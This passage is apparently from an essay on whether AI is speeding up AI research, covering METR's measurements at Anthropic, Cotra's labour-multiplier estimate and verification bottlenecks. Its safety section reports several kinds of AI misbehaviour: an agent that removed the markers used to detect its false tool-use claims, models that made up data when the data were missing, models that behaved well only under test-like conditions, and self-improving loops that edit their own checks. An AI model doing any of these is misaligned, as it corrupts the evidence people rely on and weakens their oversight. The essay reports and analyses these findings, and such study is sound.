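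Whitfill and Wu, whose work Chen and colleagues describe, estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, which would permit a software-only acceleration. In a second model, which accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art training runs, they were complements, so computing power would limit research progress. Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If small experiments are enough, the same chips can run many of them. The data also end in 2024, so they provide little evidence about researchers who can run thousands of agents at once.

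### Whether mathematics is a precedent

Mathematics seems to support the faster view because AI went from school problems to famous open ones in a few years. But mathematics also had an unusually good verifier. A proof checker can verify a proof without a laboratory or a months-long training run, and the proof doesn't need to be retested at a larger scale.

Some AI research is easy to check, because code runs or fails and a benchmark gives a number. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It noted that answers in both fields are easy to check automatically, and warned that harder-to-check tasks may not have seen the same acceleration. Progress on another measure, in which models had no external tools, did not accelerate in the same way. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that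 measure, so it might have missed a change.

Even in mathematics, some judgements take much longer than checking a proof. In a conversation with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but the value of a new concept depends on what later mathematicians do with it. The value of a new training method also depends on what later researchers do with it, although in AI this usually becomes clear within months or years.

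METR's second November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is the most direct evidence on whether progress carries over to tasks that are hard to score. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on largely software-based tasks have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and they reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

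The report also finds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. For some tasks in the new suite, METR could only estimate how long people would take, and its estimates were far longer than the times for the original tasks. Evaluators therefore face their own verification problem, because longer and more open-ended tasks cost more to test and leave more room for disagreement about success.

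Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks of this kind greatly overstate what AI can do in real research because they favour tasks that a machine can mark. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability on September 1. That was 133 times Naam's central estimate for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google, both based on data the companies had published about their internal work.

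The twelve-minute figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that agents can do work that would take a researcher a few days. Both can be true if agents often succeed at long tasks but fail at more than a fifth of quite short ones. That pattern would make verification more important, because someone would have to find the failures. One weakness of the comparison is that it converts one kind of score into another. Naam also discusses critics' objections that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies.

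### The speed-up measured at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the loop itself in its other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the company's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4 times, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

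METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The public can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have shown whether the guess was right.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster researchers would have to be if AI had doubled overall progress. Cotra works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

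1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training, and their growth rates add up. If algorithms normally contribute as much as computing power, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total means tripling the growth from algorithms. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much, their growth has to rise 2.5 times. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses 2 to 3 times.
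2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, the speed of this research is the square root of the labour multiplier. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier must keep growing to sustain the new pace. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to 10 times.

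Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is consistent with Cotra's figure. This agreement is encouraging, but people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumed elasticity.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and that METR's staff had not expected such a large effect. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would matter most here.

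The measured speed-up is consistent with the bottleneck argument. If slow verification takes 30% of research time, making the other work ten times faster would give a 2.7-fold speed-up, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3 for research on algorithms. An elasticity of 1 would give 3.2. The two models give similar results today but very different ones at a labour multiplier of 1,000, so we cannot determine which is right from a year of doubled progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, where verification is easiest.

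### Safety properties that the loop does not measure

A research loop improves what its experiments measure, but some alignment failures are hard to measure, such as a model behaving well only when a situation looks like a test. In a hypothetical example, checking takes 70% of the time in alignment research and 30% in capability research. If AI makes all the other work ten times as fast but does not speed up checking, alignment research becomes 1.4 times as fast and capability research 2.7 times as fast, so alignment falls further behind even though AI helps both fields.

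OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on alignment and help build defences against dangerous AI. It would help most where alignment researchers have tests they can trust. Without such tests, AI systems would produce more proposals than people could judge, and the alignment of those systems might itself be in doubt.

Properties that are not measured may also get worse. When researchers tried to stop the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version earned a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect such claims. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which the only honest response was to admit that a task could not be done. Seven leading models failed it 34.2% of the time. When the necessary data were missing, all seven made up data and differed only in whether they disclosed it. A model that invents research results damages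 the verification that self-improvement depends on.

Errors can also build up over generations. If a model helps to judge its successor, it may approve faults that the two share, and the next model may judge by the same standards. Chen and colleagues see a small-scale version of this in self-rewarding training, where rewards based on confidence overvalue confident mistakes. They consider it a plausible way for misalignment in today's models to grow.

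A self-improvement loop may change its own tests or the process that uses them, so testing each new version may not be a sufficient safeguard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that changes to the improvement mechanism can invalidate earlier verification and make human oversight less effective. Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that no automatic check can judge all such changes perfectly, but it does not rule out a useful check. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a proposal to keep safety controls outside the agent's own software so that the agent cannot edit them, but the controls would still need a reliable way to recognise harmful changes.

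Developers also need to know when to slow down. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is reached when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it might very soon reach this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on how a developer could prove to outsiders that its training loop had stayed below such a limit.
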